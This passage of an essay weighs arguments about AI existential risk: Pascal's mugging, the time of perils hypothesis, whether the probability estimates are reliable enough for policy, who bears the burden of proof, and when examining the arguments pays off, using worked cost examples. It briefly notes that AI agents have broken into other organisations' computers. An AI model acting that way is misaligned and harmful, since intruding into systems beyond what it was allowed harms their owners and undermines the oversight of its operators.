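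Chappell was criticizing an argument by Thorstad about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the hypothesis is false, preventing extinction this century may achieve little, because another danger will probably come along later. Thorstad had written that the hypothesis is probably false. Chappell objected that this isn't enough, because even a small chance that it is true would make the expected stakes enormous. Ruth would make the same mistake if she argued that nobody needs to do anything about the risk from AI because it probably won't kill everyone.

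Thorstad calls Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". His objection goes like this:

1. The time of perils hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence. In its strong versions, the risk is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, will fall within a few centuries by a factor of at least 10,000, and will then stay low for a million years or more.
2. Nobody has produced enough evidence to make it much more plausible.
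3. People should therefore give it a very low credence.
4. The gambit disputes neither of the first two premises. It just assigns the hypothesis a probability such as 1 per cent and points out that this would be enough.

Thorstad adds that anyone can argue this way about a scenario with high enough stakes. Blaise Pascal argued that people should act as if God exists, because the reward for being right is infinite and the loss from being wrong is small. Critics replied that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. This would matter a great deal if it were true, but nobody should give it a 1 per cent chance. At most 100 incompatible hypotheses can have a probability of 1 per cent each, and people can invent far more than 100 stories about the distant future.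 An argument that needs several unlikely claims is also much less likely to be right than one that needs a single such claim. If it needs three independent claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 1 in a million.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1 per cent figure was an illustration, and that critics have to show the probability is negligible, which is harder than showing it is low. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the time of carols. He also denies that either side can treat its own prior as the default and demand that the other refute it.

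Chappell's claim seems right as he wrote it, and so does his view that "probably false" is a bad reason to stop thinking about a danger. But applying his principle requires a probability that the principle can't provide. One reader also pointed out that a single large term doesn't determine an expected value, because many moderately bad outcomes can together outweigh one very good one, even if none of them is its exact opposite. The third premise therefore has to cover much more than exact opposites.

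Colin needs evidence before he can use the principle. He can't reach 1 per cent just by noting that he can't rule out AI doom, since he can't strictly rule out the carols either.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger demands £10 from Colin and threatens to use magical powers to kill a quadrillion people in another universe if Colin refuses. Colin is almost certain that this is nonsense, but if he gives it even a 1 in a trillion chance, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, so paying the £10 seems worthwhile. This problem is called Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits it to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who proposed it as a version of Pascal's wager without infinite rewards.

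The stranger's argument is flawed because anyone could make it by threatening a large enough massacre. A second stranger could threaten the same massacre if Colin *does* pay the first. If a stakes argument supports every alarming claim equally well, it gives no reason to act on one claim rather than its opposite.

One solution is to treat a threat as less credible the bigger it gets. If the stranger multiplies his victims by ten and Colin finds the story at least ten times harder to believe, the expected loss doesn't grow. Chappell is inclined to dismiss muggers in this way. Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) defends a view in between, on which reasonable people can differ about the most extreme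 cases but must very often go by expected value in real life.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues that an estimate of expected lives lost should not sway people much until they are confident about a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the harm, and have looked for other hypotheses for which probability times harm is similar or larger. The threat made by Pascal's mugger meets none of these conditions.

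The Pascal's mugging objection applies less well to AI risk. Eight billion people are alive now, so the harm is enormous even if one ignores future generations. The probabilities are also much larger than in a Pascal's mugging. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent and denies that he is making a Pascal's wager argument. Price likewise thinks the mugging objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

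A 10 per cent estimate isn't enough to distinguish AI risk from Pascal's mugging, because a mugger could claim 10 per cent too. A better reason to treat them differently is that the evidence about AI doesn't depend on the size of the threat. AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and this would be worrying even if the worst they could do was crash a bank. The mugger's only evidence is his story, which becomes less believable as the threat he describes gets bigger.

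Rival hypotheses are harder for the argument from high stakes to deal with in the case of AI risk. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics compete with AI risk for money and attention. Advanced AI might also protect people from those dangers, in which case delaying it could lead to more deaths. This possibility only partly offsets the danger of AI, but a stakes argument that omits it is one-sided.

The probability that matters for a decision is the chance that an action makes a difference, which can be much smaller than the chance of catastrophe. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a 1 in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which nobody considers fanatical even though the risk of death on such a ride is about 1 in a million.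 But if the effect is proportional to the money, a single $10 donation has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of averting the catastrophe. Whether this looks like a sensible precaution or a Pascal's mugging depends partly on whether one considers a country's budget or a single donor's.

### Policy without reliable probabilities

Even a sensible stakes argument needs a rough probability, and some critics think nobody has one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare existing estimates to a claim that there is an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Anyone who heard that would ask for the evidence. They think a forecaster could justify a number in only three ways:

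- By induction from similar past events, as car insurers do. Nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
- By deduction from a reliable model. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as the size increases, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government.
- By personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions.

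Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the third method is the most original. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. So we can't tell from a superforecaster's excellent record whether a 1 per cent estimate should have been one in a million.

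They also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and that "some experts guessed 10 per cent" is a poor explanation to give a company that can no longer release its models openly. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

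Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against letting precise numbers decide policy, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because zero is also an unsupported estimate. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies must help if the risk is negligible but need not help if it is high. Chappell had similarly argued in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think* (2024) that people who refuse to give rough numbers often treat something as zero without admitting it.

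The missing estimate matters more for some policies than for others. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* calls existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, but it still supports Finland's policy of keeping vital services running in unexpected crises, including digital ones. Such a measure is worth having at almost any probability of an AI catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI might be worthwhile if that probability is 10 per cent and a disaster if it is 0.01 per cent, so a government that can't tell which is closer to the truth would struggle to decide whether to impose one.

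The *International AI Safety Report*, which the same essay criticises, describes a dilemma in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave it too late to act. One commenter added that keeping the status quo is also a decision. The essay's author replied that it is often the best one, since the money could go to something with proven benefits. That is a fair answer about charitable donations, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to allow a powerful AI system, because either choice could do serious harm.

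### Who has to make the case

Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because missing a real catastrophe would do so much harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because restrictions take away other people's freedom. Both can be right because they are mostly discussing different measures. A judge needs much less evidence to let the police search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner. Similarly, a small chance of catastrophe might justify making an AI company open its systems to inspectors without justifying a ban on building them.

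The survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues demand from sceptics can serve the same purpose. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh finds an assumption of doom in their approach. That assumption can be an ordinary precaution about who has to make a case before going ahead, rather than a belief. Drug regulators make a company show that a new medicine is reasonably safe before selling it, without having to believe that the medicine is poison.

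Such a rule has limits. A company could show that its own systems are safe while the economy as a whole becomes more fragile, much as the financial system gradually lost its resilience without anyone correcting it. Precautions can also kill people, as when a regulator delays a drug that works. If both building AI and not building it could end very badly, a decision-maker can't choose between them just by trying to avoid the worst outcome, and must still compare probabilities and harms.

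### When examining the arguments pays

A doctoral researcher quoted in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter says people care about the probability of doom only as it relates to specific decisions. So it helps to start with a decision and ask what probability would change it.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost £1 million. A precaution that would certainly prevent it costs £50,000, so it is worth taking only if the chance is above 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, she does not take it. She could also examine the arguments first. There is a 1 in 10 chance that this would raise her credence to 8.2 per cent, and a 9 in 10 chance that it would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these average 1 per cent, which is her current credence.

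| | Ruth's credence | What she does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't examine the arguments | 1 per cent | Takes no precaution | £10,000 |
| She examines them and they look strong (1 in 10) | 8.2 per cent | Takes the precaution | £50,000 |
| She examines them and they look weak (9 in 10) | 0.2 per cent | Takes no precaution | £2,000 |

If she examines the arguments, her average cost is £6,800, which is £3,200 less than if she doesn't. She should therefore examine them if doing so costs less than £3,200, even though she will most likely find that she was right not to take the precaution.

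Examining the arguments benefits her only because it might change what she does. If they could raise her credence only to 4.6 per cent, she would skip the precaution whatever she found, so examining them would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if she were such a poor judge that reading them shouldn't change her credence at all. In that case, she might do better to pay someone else to read them.

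Investigating a risk can be worthwhile for someone who is already worried about it, as well as for someone who is relaxed about it. Colin, who starts at 60 per cent, would take the precaution without reading anything. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance that reading would lower his estimate to 2 per cent. He would then skip the precaution, saving £50,000, and accept an expected loss of £20,000, so he would be £30,000 better off. An 8 per cent chance of that gain makes the reading worth £2,400.

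A real catastrophe would cost far more than £1 million, but few people control a precaution that would prevent it. Suppose the loss is £10 trillion, the precaution costs £500 billion, and the probabilities are the same as Ruth's. If one person could decide alone whether to take the precaution, that person's examination of the arguments would be worth £32 billion to the world. The value falls in proportion to the person's chance of deciding the matter.

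A private citizen might have a 1 in a billion chance of changing the decision with a vote or a letter. Her reading would then be worth £32, and nearly all of that benefit would go to other people. That might justify an evening of reading, but not the 80 hours that the median sceptic spent in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study.

For a legislator with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the decision, the figure is £32 million, which is easily enough to pay for staff, hearings and an independent report. The legislator can delegate the reading, but being too busy is a poor excuse if nobody else did it either. A legislator who votes for a restriction also owes the public the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

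An AI developer whose decision has a 1 in 10 chance of determining the outcome should value the examination at £3.2 billion. It can also learn things that outsiders can't, by testing its systems before anyone else has them. But the developer may have to pay for the whole precaution while suffering only a small share of the loss, say 1 per cent. Even if disaster were certain without the precaution, going ahead would cost the developer £100 billion, while the precaution would cost it £500 billion. Acting only in its own interest, it would never take the precaution, so it would have no reason to pay for the examination.

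The developer's duty to investigate must therefore come from exposing other people to a danger they haven't agreed to. Similarly, the duty to check a car's brakes falls on the driver, not on pedestrians. The figures in these examples are invented, but the three cases differ so much that much better figures would probably leave them in the same order.

### Declining to look and declining to judge

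As a private citizen, Ruth may have a good reason not to examine the arguments. But that reason is about her time and influence, so it isn't evidence about AI. Similarly, a court may excuse a sick man from jury service, but his illness isn't evidence that the defendant is innocent.

Ruth can honestly say that she hasn't looked into AI risk and doubts that doing so would change what she does. To claim that the risk isn't real, she needs other support, such as a base rate she can defend. In the example, her credence is 1 per cent, but she also thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that investigating properly would make it more than eight times higher. She should mention that chance too if anyone asks how sure she is.

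Colin can support precautions that impose little burden without reading much. If a rule requiring AI accidents to be reported would be worth having even at a 0.1 per cent probability of catastrophe, he doesn't need to know whether the probability is 1 per cent or 20. But high stakes aren't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, and they don't justify demanding a ban that makes sense only above a certain probability if he has never tried to estimate whether the risk is that high.
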